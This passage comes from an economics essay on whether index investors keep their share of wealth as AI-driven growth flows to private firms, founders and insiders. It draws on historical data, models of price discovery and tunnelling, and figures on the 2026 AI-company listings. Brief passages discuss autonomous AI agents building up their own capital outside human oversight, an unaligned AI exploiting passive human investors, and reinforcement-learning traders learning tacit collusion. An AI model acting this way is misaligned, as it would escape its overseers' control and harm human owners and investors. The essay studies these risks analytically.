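The difficulty is deciding how long a round lasts. Beren says that faster growth makes rounds shorter, so we can measure them by growth instead of time. Suppose newcomers receive a fraction *λ* of all newly created capital, and then invest it like everyone else. When total capital *W* grows by a small amount *dW*, an existing owner's share *s* changes by

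*ds*/*s* = −*λ* × *dW*/*W*

Adding up these changes gives

share now = original share × (*W* at the start / *W* now)^*λ*

| Newcomers' part of new capital | Left after tenfold growth | After thousandfold growth | After millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| 10% | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 32% | 3% | 0.1% |

A leak of 1% of new capital is therefore almost harmless, since total capital would have to double 100 times before the original owners lost half their share. Beren's argument depends on a much larger leak. He thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value. With a 50% leak, they would lose half their share in two doublings.

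The original owners' share also levels off above zero if the fraction of capital that newcomers take each round shrinks fast enough. If newcomers took 1% of all capital in the first round, 0.5% in the second, and half the previous percentage in each later round, the original owners would keep about 98% forever. And when the newcomers are human, their gains reduce the original owners' share without reducing humanity's.

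### Did Britain's landowners lose their wealth this way?

Beren cites the landed aristocracy as historical evidence. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, but within one or two centuries they were of minor importance at best. He thinks humans who own today's capital could lose their position in the same way.

Data on British wealth support the claim that owners of old assets lose share, but suggest that the loss was slow. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of Britain's capital around 1700 and less than a tenth by 1910. A family that owned 1% of the farmland throughout, and nothing else, would have lost at least four fifths of its share of the country's capital. Over two centuries, that is roughly 1% a year, less than the family would lose by spending 3% of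 its wealth each year.

Landowners also stayed at the top for longer than the comparison implies. W. D. Rubinstein's *Men of Property* (1981), a study of the estates of the very rich, found that more than half of Britain's wealthiest men were still landowners until about 1880, over a century after the first cotton mills. Their position then worsened quickly, for reasons that had little to do with new British firms. Cheap grain from America roughly halved the price of wheat between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell. Parliament introduced a new estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8% and had raised it to 40% by 1919.

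Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins (2015) used rare surnames to follow English families, whether or not they owned land, from 1858 to 2012. They estimate that about 70–75% of a family's advantage in wealth, measured in logarithms, passed to each generation. At that rate, a family that starts with 100 times the typical wealth would have two to three times the typical wealth five generations later. Old wealth therefore fades over more than a century, partly because estates are divided among heirs.

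Holding only one kind of asset seems to have hurt landowners more than being slow. Those whose land contained coal or lay under a growing city did very well without being especially quick. The family of the Dukes of Westminster, whose farmland became Mayfair and Belgravia, is still among Britain's richest. Other landowners couldn't easily diversify, because a legal arrangement called strict settlement stopped many heirs from selling the family estate. Parliament didn't give them a general power to sell until 1882, after grain prices had started to fall.

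The landowners never tried anything like indexing, which weakens the comparison as evidence against index funds. But it supports Beren's narrower claim that they would have struggled to do it. Most cotton mills and ironworks were private partnerships that grew by reinvesting their profits, and until 1825 British law made it hard to set up a company with tradable shares. Railways were the main exception. They needed so much money that they had to sell shares to the public, and some landowners bought shares early. The Marquess of Stafford, whose family income came partly from a rival canal, took about a fifth of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in the 1820s. AI companies are more like railways than cotton mills in their need for huge amounts of outside capital.

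### How much growth happens out of reach?

According to Trammell, private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Someone who owned 1% of every listed firm and no private ones would have seen their share of corporate capital fall from 0.92% to 0.81%, a loss of about 0.5% a year, or about twice the estimated cost of an index fund's trades. The 8% and 19% figures compare the value of closely held companies with the assets of all non-financial corporations, so they include old family businesses as well as start-ups and are only a rough guide to where growth happens.

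Trammell notes that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, largely by taking customers from established ones. These firms are usually private at that stage, so the gains go to their founders, early employees and private investors. Much of their value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess, and a firm that published the details would help its competitors. A large investor can pay experts to assess the technology in confidence, but small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares and the firm has little reason to sell to them.

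He expects this trend to continue as technology accounts for more of firms' value. Rising inequality could strengthen it, because companies go public to raise money from a larger pool. If a few people owned nearly everything, few companies would pay the costs of a listing "to get access to everyone else's nickels". AI could also reverse the trend by making it cheaper to value technology or easier to pool small savings.

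In *Earnings Growth: The Two Percent Dilution* (2003), William Bernstein and Robert Arnott measured how much new shares and new companies diluted existing shareholders over the twentieth century. They found that dividends per share grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy. Part of the economy's growth came from new companies, which existing shares gave no claim on. On Pedersen's figures, reinvested dividends would have roughly paid for the new shares, so the 2% is closer to the yearly loss of someone who spent every dividend than to that of a passive holder who reinvested them.

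*Displacement Risk and Asset Returns* (2012), by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, presents a model in which inventors create products that take profits from existing firms, and existing owners can't fully insure themselves against the loss. Many of the inventors belong to generations that haven't yet entered the market, so today's investors can't buy a stake in their ideas. Investors can partly protect themselves by buying "growth" companies, which are better at developing some of the new products themselves. But other investors want the same protection, so these shares are expensive and earn less on average. In this model, a diversified shareholder loses some of their share of wealth to newcomers even when every existing market works perfectly.

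The losses could be large because a few companies produce most of the gains. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder measured how much more wealth each of about 25,000 US companies listed at some time between 1926 and 2016 had created for its shareholders than short-term government debt would have. The best 4% of companies accounted for the whole net gain, and 90 companies accounted for half of it. More than half of all shares did worse over their lifetimes than government debt.

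An index fund handles this well within the listed market because it owns every winner from the day it buys the company. Owning a sample of start-ups is a poor substitute for owning all of them, as the same figures show. An investor who picked 100 of Bessembinder's companies at random would have had about a 70% chance of missing all 90 of the companies that made half the gains. The average of many such samples would match the market, but most samples would fall short of it. Start-ups' results are probably even more unequal than those of listed companies.

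### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

SpaceX shows how large a firm can now become before the public can buy its shares. Google and the fund manager Fidelity invested in it in 2015 at a valuation of about $10 billion. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, it raised $75 billion by selling less than 5% of its shares, which implies a value of over $1.5 trillion. Some of the increase came from its takeover of Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier that year.

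Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was worth about $180 billion in December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. It was five years old when it listed on 19 November 2026 at a value of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the seven founders' stake at about 10%, or nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

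OpenAI is still private. It was worth $500 billion in December 2025 and is now looking for investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027 and is struggling to raise the $20 billion it wants.

The earlier figures may be too high. A private company's reported value is usually the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, but the newest shares often have extra protections that make them worth more than the others. Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev (2020) estimated that this method overstated the value of private companies valued at over $1 billion by almost half, on average. A listed company's value can also depend on which shares are counted. At its first closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion based on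 the shares it had issued and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares it may still have to issue, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Even so, the growth before the listing matters much more than the discount in the offering. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, a fairly ordinary gain for an IPO. An index fund that waited to buy in the market missed that 17%, but it had already missed a roughly eightfold rise in the company's value over the previous year. Some of that rise was money new investors had put in.

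Index holders did own a little of these companies through other listed firms. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, and Amazon was another main backer. Someone with 1% of every listed company therefore indirectly owned at least 0.27% of OpenAI and 0.14% of Anthropic at those dates, or about a quarter and a seventh of a proportional 1% stake. Sales of new shares have since diluted both holdings. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other listed companies bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the IPO, but most of the growth I have described had already happened by then.

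Together the three companies are worth about $4.75 trillion, while all other listed US companies are worth roughly $70 trillion. A holder with 1% of the others and no stake in these three, direct or indirect, would own about 0.94% of the total. That one-time loss of 6% reduces the holder's share about as much as spending 3% a year for two years.

The same figures give a very rough estimate of *λ*. The US stock market was worth about $25 trillion in 2015, so it has since gained about $45 trillion, while the three companies have gained nearly $5 trillion. The owners of those companies received about a tenth of the new value. At that rate, a passive holder would lose half its share by the time total capital had grown a thousandfold. This would take about 75 years at the growth rate since 2015, but one year in Scott Alexander's example, where investments grow 1,000-fold a year. Counting all other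 private firms would raise the estimate, and counting the stakes that listed companies held would lower it.

### When can index funds buy?

Index providers used to make new companies wait months to join an index, but most have now shortened the wait for very large ones. A company can now join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, down from a minimum of three months, if it would rank among the 40 largest members, according to Nasdaq's *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026). When Nasdaq (2026) consulted investors on the change, professional fund managers mostly supported it, while several individual investors objected that fast entry could push index money into unproven or overpriced companies.

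The table takes its waiting times from Mint's *How SpaceX benefits as Nasdaq eases its index inclusion rules* (2026) and Anthropic's entry dates from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* and MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

| Index provider or index | Usual wait for a very large new company | Anthropic's entry |
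|---|---|---|
| FTSE Russell | 5 trading days | 21 December 2026 |
| MSCI | 10 trading days | 30 November 2026 |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | 21 December 2026 |
| S&P 500 | At least 12 months, plus profits | Not yet eligible |

S&P Dow Jones Indices considered cutting its waiting period for newly listed companies to six months but decided against it. It also kept its requirement that a company make a profit over the past year and in the latest quarter. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *SpaceX set to join Nasdaq 100*. Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026) reports that analysts at Evercore ISI don't expect it to make an annual profit until 2027. The profit rule protects investors from some bad companies, but it also keeps them out of any firm that grows quickly by spending more than it earns.

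Faster entry doesn't give index holders a proportional stake, because most indexes count only the shares that the public can trade. If a fund owns 1% of every company's tradable shares, and only 5% of one company's shares trade, the fund owns 0.05% of that company. The founders and early investors still receive most of any further growth.

Nasdaq's new rules limit a company's weight to three times its tradable fraction, so SpaceX entered the Nasdaq-100 at less than 15% of its full size. Towfighi (2026), in *SpaceX is joining the Nasdaq 100. Here’s what to know*, calculates that an investor with $100 in the index owned about $1 of SpaceX. At SpaceX's full size, the investor would have owned at least $6 of it. The weight will rise as early investors become free to sell, but index funds will have to buy those shares at the market price at that time.

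The same limit applies to Anthropic. The research firm Intropic estimates that index funds will buy up to 30% of the shares in the offering by the end of 2026. That is only about 2% of the company, compared with the 7–8% they usually buy when a company joins the S&P 500.

### Would earlier access help?

Some people reply that the public isn't missing much, because early investors also pay for the start-ups that fail. The venture capital firm Correlation Ventures found that about 65% of more than 21,000 investments in US start-ups from 2004 to 2013 lost money, and only 4% returned ten times the investment or more. Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan (2014) found that the average venture capital fund from the 1990s did better than the stock market after fees, but the average fund from the 2000s did worse.

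This is good evidence that savers needn't envy the typical venture investor. But it doesn't show that the leak is small, because fund returns leave out what founders and employees receive. In the example with ten founders, the investors break even but still lose half their share of total capital to the successful founder. Founders also take large risks. Robert Hall and Susan Woodward (2010) found that nearly three quarters of the founders of venture-backed companies received nothing when they sold or closed the business. Founders' average reward may be fair for the risk they take, but it still dilutes everyone else's share.

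Funds that invest in private companies are opening to ordinary savers. In August 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to make it easier for workplace retirement plans to offer them. The ARK Venture Fund, which is open to small investors, has held shares in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it charges nearly 3% a year. A holder who paid that on all their capital would lose half their share of wealth in about 24 years, unless the fund's returns made up for it. Demand can also push the price of such funds far above the value of their holdings. In April 2024, shares in Destiny Tech100, a listed fund that owned part of SpaceX, briefly cost around twenty times what its assets were worth.

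None of these funds is passive in Sharpe's sense, because they hold only the companies that agree to sell them shares. The best start-ups can choose their investors, so a fund that accepts every offer may end up with too many of the weaker ones. Uninformed buyers face the same problem in IPOs.

Governments could help by getting more companies to go public early. Trammell suggests lighter rules for public companies, or stricter rules or higher taxes for private ones. He also suggests letting banks invest deposits more freely, so that small savers could pool their money and get returns closer to those of large investors. He cites a more drastic proposal from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested in 2025 that countries could merge their leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies and regulate them like utilities. Index funds could then own their full share of the most important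 AI firms, provided the merger happened before most of the growth.

### Who would own an AI founder?

Trammell argues that the leak to founders will end once the founders are AI systems. An AI founder would be capital that somebody owns and can leave to their heirs, so its earnings would go to its owner. New entrepreneurs break up old concentrations of wealth today, but he expects this to stop with AI founders. His argument is a new form of Christiano's argument about owning the "lucky strangers".

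This would protect the human share of wealth but not necessarily a passive holder's. If a private company owned the successful AI founder in the earlier example, the 500 would go to that company's few shareholders. Index holders would receive their part only if the owner were a listed company.

Unlike Trammell, Beren assumes that some AI agents act for themselves and build up their own capital. A reader who commented on Trammell's essay cites Beren for the view that AI systems will probably end up owning most capital, and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Beren disagree mainly about whether AI systems can own wealth. If AI systems can't, every gain they make belongs to some human or human institution.

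How much AI systems could keep matters as much as whether they could keep anything. The earlier example economy has capital of 1,000 and a yearly product of 100, of which 70 pays for labour. Suppose AI systems do all the labour, humans own all the capital at the start, and everyone saves everything. If the AI systems keep the whole 70 each year, the human share of capital falls to half in about 11 years. If their owners collect 99% of the 70, leaving the AI systems 0.7 a year, that takes about a thousand years.

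AI systems can't currently own property in their own names, and in 2024 Utah barred its government by law from recognizing them as legal persons. There may be ways around such rules. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law could let software control a limited liability company with no human members. An AI system could also control a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's legal permission.

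Beren wants to stop AI populations from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves without human oversight. He thinks companies have little economic reason to build fully independent agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy. By contrast, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should have the right to make contracts and own property. They think a system with something to lose would have more reason to cooperate with humans than to fight them.

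## Does index investing work only because others set prices?

An index fund can't buy a company in proportion to its value until someone has decided what the company is worth. Informed traders do this by buying shares that look cheap and selling shares that look expensive. Index funds contribute almost nothing to this process, which is called price discovery.

In the betting model described earlier, the price of outcome A would have started at 0.557 whether the active traders owned 70% of all wealth or 0.7%, because passive holders only follow the price. If there were no active traders at, all passive holders would be copying each other, and the model would be consistent with any price. But we can't use the model to work out how few active traders are enough, because its traders get their information for free.

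### Why can't prices reveal everything?

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz asked what happens when information costs money. Suppose a company's shares are worth either 90 or 110, with equal odds, and finding out which costs 1. If nobody pays, the price stays near 100. An investor who pays and gets good news can then buy at 100 and gain 10 on every share.

Other people notice this and pay too, until there are so many of them that good news pushes the price all the way to 110 and bad news pushes it down to 90. Anyone can then learn the news for free by looking at the price, so no one has a reason to keep paying. Once people stop, the price goes back to 100 and research becomes profitable again. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that a competitive market can't settle down if information is costly and prices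 reveal all of it.

In their model, the market can reach an equilibrium if prices also move for reasons unrelated to research. A risky asset pays *θ* + *ε*. Research can reveal *θ*, but nobody can predict *ε*. The supply of the asset also varies at random, for instance because some owners need cash. When the price is low, a trader who hasn't done the research can't tell whether others have found bad news or owners are selling for unrelated reasons. The price therefore reveals only part of *θ*, and people who paid for the research can profit from knowing the rest.

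Traders keep paying for research until the informed ones, after costs, are no better off than the others. At that point

(variance of the payoff for someone who sees only the price) / (variance for someone who did the research) = *e*^(2*ac*)

where *c* is the cost of research and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.05, a trader who relies on the price faces about 10.5% more variance than one who did the research. The amount of random selling doesn't appear in the formula. More of it hides more information, but this makes research more profitable and attracts more researchers, and in the model the two effects cancel exactly.

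Passive holders don't pay for research, but they still trade at prices that reflect much of it. They are even less active than the uninformed traders in the model, because they want the same fraction of a company at any price, while the uninformed traders buy more when the price looks low.

### What would happen if everyone were passive?

Pedersen describes a market in which all investors are passive, both when companies first sell shares and afterwards. When a company offers shares, every investor asks for their usual fraction without checking the price. Almost anyone can take a company public at any price, so new listings boom. Many of the new companies go bankrupt, investors lose confidence and leave, and share prices collapse. Then even good companies can't raise money.

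This would also stop passive holding from preserving a constant share of wealth. Suppose passive holders own all the wealth there is, which consists of 500 in cash and companies worth 1,000. A promoter starts a worthless company and sells it to them for 500. Each holder still owns the same fraction of every previously listed company, and the holders' wealth relative to one another is unchanged, but the promoter now has a third of all wealth.

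An index provider could refuse to admit unprofitable companies, as S&P does for the S&P 500. That would keep out this promoter, but it wouldn't limit the price index funds pay for the companies it admits, so the owners of a real company with small profits could still sell it for a hundred times what it is worth.

Pedersen's market is unlikely to arise by accident, because Grossman and Stiglitz's argument also works in reverse. If nobody is checking prices, the first investor to start can make a fortune. The more realistic danger is that passive investing grows large enough to make prices less accurate, though not absurd.

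### How much of the market is passive?

In June 2026, index funds held 63.8% of the money in US funds that buy American shares, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026). But most American shares belong to other investors, including pension funds, hedge funds and individuals. The Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026) reports that these index funds owned 19% of the US stock market at the end of 2025, up from 11% ten years earlier. Active funds owned another 11%.

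Some of those other investors are passive too. *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is* (Chinco and Sammon, 2024) estimates how much money tracks indexes from the burst of trading on days when companies join or leave one. By this estimate, passive investors owned 33.5% of the US market in 2021, when index funds owned 16%. The difference includes the holdings of institutions that run their own index portfolios and of active managers who quietly stay close to an index. If the ratio of total passive ownership to index fund ownership was the same at the end of 2025, passive investors owned about 40% of the market.

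The world average is lower. *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms* (Becker, Fahlenbrach and Mahdikhani, 2026) classified investors by what they held and found that index-based ownership rose from 3.0% of the world's stock market in 2004 to 16.9% in 2023. The number of companies in which index-based investors owned at least a tenth of the shares rose from 232 to about 5,300 over the same period, with half of the 5,300 outside the US.

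S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Don't Shoot the Messenger* (2017) argues that even a large passive share matters little, because prices depend on who trades rather than who owns. S&P again has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument is reasonable. Index funds trade little for their size, and a small group of active investors could keep prices accurate by trading more, though whether they do is an empirical question.

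### Do the remaining active investors make up for it?

Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025) studied this question in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* using the portfolios of US institutions. They measured each investor's elasticity, which is how strongly its demand responds to price. An investor with an elasticity of 2 wants about 2% more shares when the price falls by 1%, and a passive holder has an elasticity of zero.

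In Haddad and colleagues' model, investors respond less to price when other investors respond more, because fewer bargains are left. This reaction is hard to separate from each investor's natural style, so they used the fact that the same investor faces different competitors in different shares. They estimated that when the average elasticity (responsiveness to price) for a share rises by 1, an individual investor's elasticity falls by about 3.

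If a fraction *α* of the market is active, and each active investor would have an elasticity of *E* without this reaction, the market's average elasticity *A* must satisfy

*A* = *α* × (*E* − 3*A*), so *A* = *αE* / (1 + 3*α*)

When two thirds of the market is active, a 1% fall in active investing (*α*) lowers the responsiveness of demand to price (*A*) by only about a third of 1%, because other investors offset the rest. Active investing fell by 32% over twenty years in Haddad and colleagues' data, so they conclude that the growth of passive investing made demand for individual shares about 11% less responsive to price. A purchase of a given size should therefore move the price about 12% more than it otherwise would.

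This estimate is quite sensitive to method. ETF Stream's *Rise of passives has reduced market efficiency by a third, research warns* cited an earlier draft's figure of a 35% total fall in responsiveness, which included other changes in investors' behaviour. The published 11% covers only the effect of passive investing.

Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, found an even less responsive market when they looked at shares as a whole. They estimate that investors who move $1 from bonds into shares raise the stock market's total value by about $5. To see how this could happen, suppose all savers use funds that must keep 80% of their assets in shares, and the funds hold $80 in shares and $20 in bonds. If savers add $1 in cash, the funds try to spend $0.80 of it on shares, but every share already belongs to a fund with the same rule. The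 price has to rise until the shares are worth $84, which is 80% of the new total of $105. The market's value has then risen by $4, five times the amount the funds tried to spend.

Economists still dispute how large this effect is, but it changes the value of every share by a similar percentage, so it doesn't change a passive holder's fraction of the market. It matters more to people who are buying or selling. If a large group of slow owners all needed cash at once, they could push prices down a long way before they had sold much.

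### Does index money inflate the largest companies?

Index funds spread new money across companies in proportion to their market value. *Passive investing and the rise of mega-firms* (Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, 2025) argues that this money still raises the largest companies' share prices by the greatest percentage, especially those that other investors already overvalue. Active investors would normally bet against such a company until its price fell, but the new money makes its price more volatile and the bet riskier, so they hold back. In this theory, the whole market can rise even when investors merely switch from active funds to index funds.

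The evidence fits the theory fairly well. Investment News' *Index weight gain flows to fat cat companies, study finds* reports results for funds tracking the S&P 500 over the 25 years to 2020. In quarters when a lot of money came into index funds, the largest companies beat the index. Afterwards, company-specific volatility rose twice as much for large firms as for smaller ones. Savers may buy index funds because large companies are doing well, which could partly explain the first result. But larger companies also gained more than smaller ones when they joined the index, which is harder to explain that way.

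Even if the largest companies are overpriced and their shares later fall, a passive holder keeps the same fraction of the market. The gains go to those who sold at the high price, such as founders who cashed out or companies that used their overpriced shares to buy other businesses.

### Have prices stayed informative?

In *On Index Investing* (2022), Jeffrey Coles, Davidson Heath and Matthew Ringgenberg examined companies in which index funds came to own a larger share because of changes in the Russell indexes. People did less research on these companies, as measured by Google searches and views of company filings, but prices reflected as much information as before. Grossman and Stiglitz's formula predicts this, because it doesn't include the fraction of passive investors. When some investors stop doing research, research becomes more profitable for the rest.

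Jennie Bai, Thomas Philippon and Alexi Savov (2016) also found that, since 1960, the share prices of S&P 500 companies had become better at predicting the companies' profits several years ahead. This is weaker evidence about index funds, because accounting, computing and the mix of companies all changed over the same period. Prices might have improved more without indexing.

Other results are less reassuring. Sammon (2022), in *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness*, told an audience that academics had no consensus answer. He later estimated that passive ownership had reduced the information in prices just before earnings announcements by about 16%. Haddad and colleagues also found that shares with less responsive demand tend to have less informative prices. Together, these studies suggest that passive investing did modest damage at most as it grew to around a third of the US market.

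### Would AI investors make prices more accurate?

If AI halved the cost of research in the earlier example, someone who relied on the price would face about 5.1% more variance than a researcher, instead of 10.5% more. Grossman and Stiglitz also find that better research at the same cost makes prices more accurate. Passive holders would get both benefits without paying for research. When deHaan and colleagues tested a machine-learning model on old data, the results suggested there was plenty of public information for better analysts to use.

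But cheaper computing hasn't always had this effect. Haddad and colleagues found that active investors' own responsiveness to price, apart from their reactions to each other, rose until 2007 and then fell. They suggest that computing power and large datasets may have contributed to such changes. One possible reason comes from a model by Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp (2020), in which improving technology can lead traders to spend more effort predicting other traders' orders and less studying companies. An AI system built to make money might do the same.

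In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, very cheap research can also stop trade. Once the cost falls below a certain level above zero, everyone does the research and agrees on what the asset is worth, so nobody trades. Since markets cost money to run, a market might then close, making it harder for passive holders to buy the new shares they need every year. In practice, some people would still sell because they needed cash, so the market would probably survive.

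### What if a few AI investors have most of the information?

The argument for more accurate prices assumes that anyone can buy the information and that no trader is large enough to move the price alone. Neither would be true if a few AI-run investors had the best models and exclusive data. A large informed trader usually limits its trades, because each purchase reveals some of what it knows.

Albert Kyle published the standard model of this behaviour in 1985. In a simple version, *N* traders know exactly what a share is worth and trade once, alongside people whose orders are random. Dealers see only the total of all orders and set a fair price from it. Knowing the price then removes *N*/(*N* + 1) of the uncertainty about the share's value, measured as variance. That is 50% with one informed trader and 91% with ten. If the ten learned to act as one, it would fall back to 50%.

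Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether AI traders would learn to do something like this on their own. They worked out when informed traders could collude in a repeated version of Kyle's market, then replaced the traders with reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn the most profitable trades by trial and error. The algorithms made higher profits than competition would have allowed, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate. Prices became less accurate as a result.

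Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In the first, the algorithms learn to trade gently as long as prices behave as expected. If a price move suggests that one of them is trading too aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while, which removes the profit from trading more aggressively than the others.

The second needs no such threat. An algorithm tries an aggressive trade and loses money because random orders happen to move the price against it. It then gives aggressive trading a low estimated value and rarely tries it again, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If all the algorithms learn with the same bias, they all end up trading less aggressively.

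Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. This is a fair objection to the word and might matter in court, but it makes no difference to a passive holder, who is affected by how much information the price reflects.

A better reason for doubt is that the simulations use simple algorithms in a market that no new trader can enter. A newcomer with the same information could profit by trading more aggressively than the colluding algorithms. Such collusion would probably last only if something kept newcomers out, such as the cost of computing power or exclusive access to data.

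Even then, a passive holder would lose to the AI-run investors only when buying or selling. The danger is greater if those investors also own private companies, because they would then be on the other side of trades that a passive holder can't avoid. They would know which of their companies were overpriced, and could list those and keep the best ones private. Pedersen's promoter is a more extreme example.

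### How small can the active part of the market be?

Haddad and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of what would happen if passive investing grew much further. The table compares each case with a market that is two thirds active, close to the average over the period they studied. The comparison assumes that investors would keep reacting to each other in the same way, which nobody has tested at such low levels of active investing.

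| Active part of the market | Responsiveness to price | Price change from the same purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 100% | 1× |
| 33% | 75% | 1.3× |
| 10% | 35% | 2.9× |
| 5% | 20% | 5× |
| 1% | 4% | 23× |

The first halving of active investing does fairly little damage, because the remaining investors respond more strongly. This protection weakens as their numbers fall.

The last row roughly matches Christiano's example if the humans, with 99% of the world's resources, all held index funds and the unaligned AI, with 1%, did not. The AI would then set every price. It couldn't take the humans' existing shares by trading with itself, but it could start companies and sell them to the humans for far more than they were worth. The record of index funds isn't reassuring here because it comes from markets where active investors still owned well over half of everything.

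Slow owners can avoid this without becoming a minority if enough investors compete to set prices. Those investors could be AI systems working for humans. If humans put a tenth of their wealth with competing AI managers, about 11% of the market would be active, and humans would own most of that. By the same rough calculation, responsiveness would be 37% of its usual level instead of 4%.

Each owner would prefer to let others set prices. But when too few people do it, prices become less accurate and the work pays better, so some owners should find it worthwhile. They would need to find AI managers they could trust, which index funds seemed to make unnecessary, but only a tenth of their wealth would depend on it.

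## What stops a firm's managers or a state from taking a passive holder's share?

The earlier calculations all relied on the pro-rata claim, which exists only because the law enforces it. An index fund whose investors know nothing about a business receives the same dividend per share as a founder who knows it perfectly. Without that legal rule, a passive holder would have to bargain for part of the profits, and would bargain badly.

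The people who control a company can avoid the rule by taking money out before it reaches the shareholders, or by changing who the shareholders are. A state can also cancel the shares.

### How do insiders take more than their share?

Simon Johnson, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer (2000) studied "tunnelling", the transfer of assets and profits out of a company to the people who control it. The word comes from the Czech Republic, where insiders emptied many newly privatized companies in the 1990s.

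A common way to take a passive holder's share is through a deal with a related firm. Suppose a company is worth 1,000, its founder owns 60% and a passive holder owns 1%. The founder also owns a private firm, which sells the company a data centre worth 40 for 100. The company is now worth 940. The founder has lost 36 as a shareholder but gained 60 as the private firm's owner, a net gain of 24. The passive holder's stake has fallen from 10 to 9.4.

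If the founder owned only 10% of the company but still controlled it, the same deal would earn them 54. This is one reason to worry about dual-class shares, which give insiders more votes per share than the public. With ten votes for each insider share and one for each public share, insiders need just over 9% of the company to outvote everyone else. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009) found that chief executives of US dual-class companies received more pay and made worse acquisitions when the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership was wider.

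Insiders can also issue themselves cheap shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 10 each, and the board sells the founder 50 new ones at 4. The company is now worth 1,200, or 8 a share, so the outside owners' shares have lost a fifth of their value even though no assets have left the company. British law generally protects against this by making companies offer new shares to existing owners first. A passive holder with one share could then buy half a share for 2 and end up with shares worth 12, equal to the 10 they had plus the 2 they paid. Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, doesn't require such an offer unless the company's charter does.

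Paying managers in shares has a similar effect. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a plan that could give Elon Musk new shares equal to about 12% of the company, which would reduce a 1% stake to roughly 0.9%. He gets all of them only if Tesla's value reaches $8.5 trillion, among other targets, so outside owners might gladly accept the dilution. The award is excessive only if he would have done as well for less, which is hard to know.

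A buyout at a low price is the worst of these for someone trying to keep a share of future growth. Suppose a company's shares trade at 10, but its managers know that a new product makes them worth 30. They offer 13, and enough shareholders accept that the managers can force out the rest. The passive holder makes a 30% profit but loses their claim on everything the product earns.

Sharpe's proof does not rule out this kind of loss, because active outside investors lose the same percentage as passive ones. If insiders took 1% of the value of listed companies each year and kept it, a passive holder would lose half their share of all capital in about 69 years, four times as fast as they would lose it to trading costs of 25 basis points.

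### How much difference does the law make?

Some of this is legal even in rich countries. Johnson and colleagues describe the French company SARL Peronnet, whose controlling family set up its own firm, had it build a warehouse, and rented the warehouse to SARL Peronnet. Minority shareholders sued, but the court sided with the family because the warehouse served a legitimate business purpose. French judges were reluctant to ask whether the family had paid itself too much.

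Simeon Djankov and three colleagues (2008) asked lawyers in 72 countries how their law would treat an invented "Mr James", who owns 60% of one company and 90% of another and wants the first to buy trucks from the second. Countries that made such deals harder to push through, for example by requiring a vote of the other shareholders, tended to have larger stock markets. This fits the theory that people won't buy shares where insiders can take their money, though larger markets may also create political demand for better laws. Holger Spamann (2010) rechecked a well-known earlier index of shareholder rights and corrected the scores of most countries. With the corrected scores, the main results largely disappeared.

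Prices give a more direct measure. If control brings nothing beyond an owner's part of the profits, a buyer should pay no more per share for a controlling stake than for any other. Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales (2004) compared the two prices in 393 sales of control across 39 countries. The premium averaged 14% of the company's total share value, but ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. Premiums were lower in countries with better legal protection, more newspaper readers and better tax enforcement, which suggests that publicity and tax enforcement, as well as the courts, restrain insiders. Vladimir Atanasov (2005) estimated that majority owners in Bulgaria in the 1990s, where the law hardly restrained them, could take more than 85% of a company's value.

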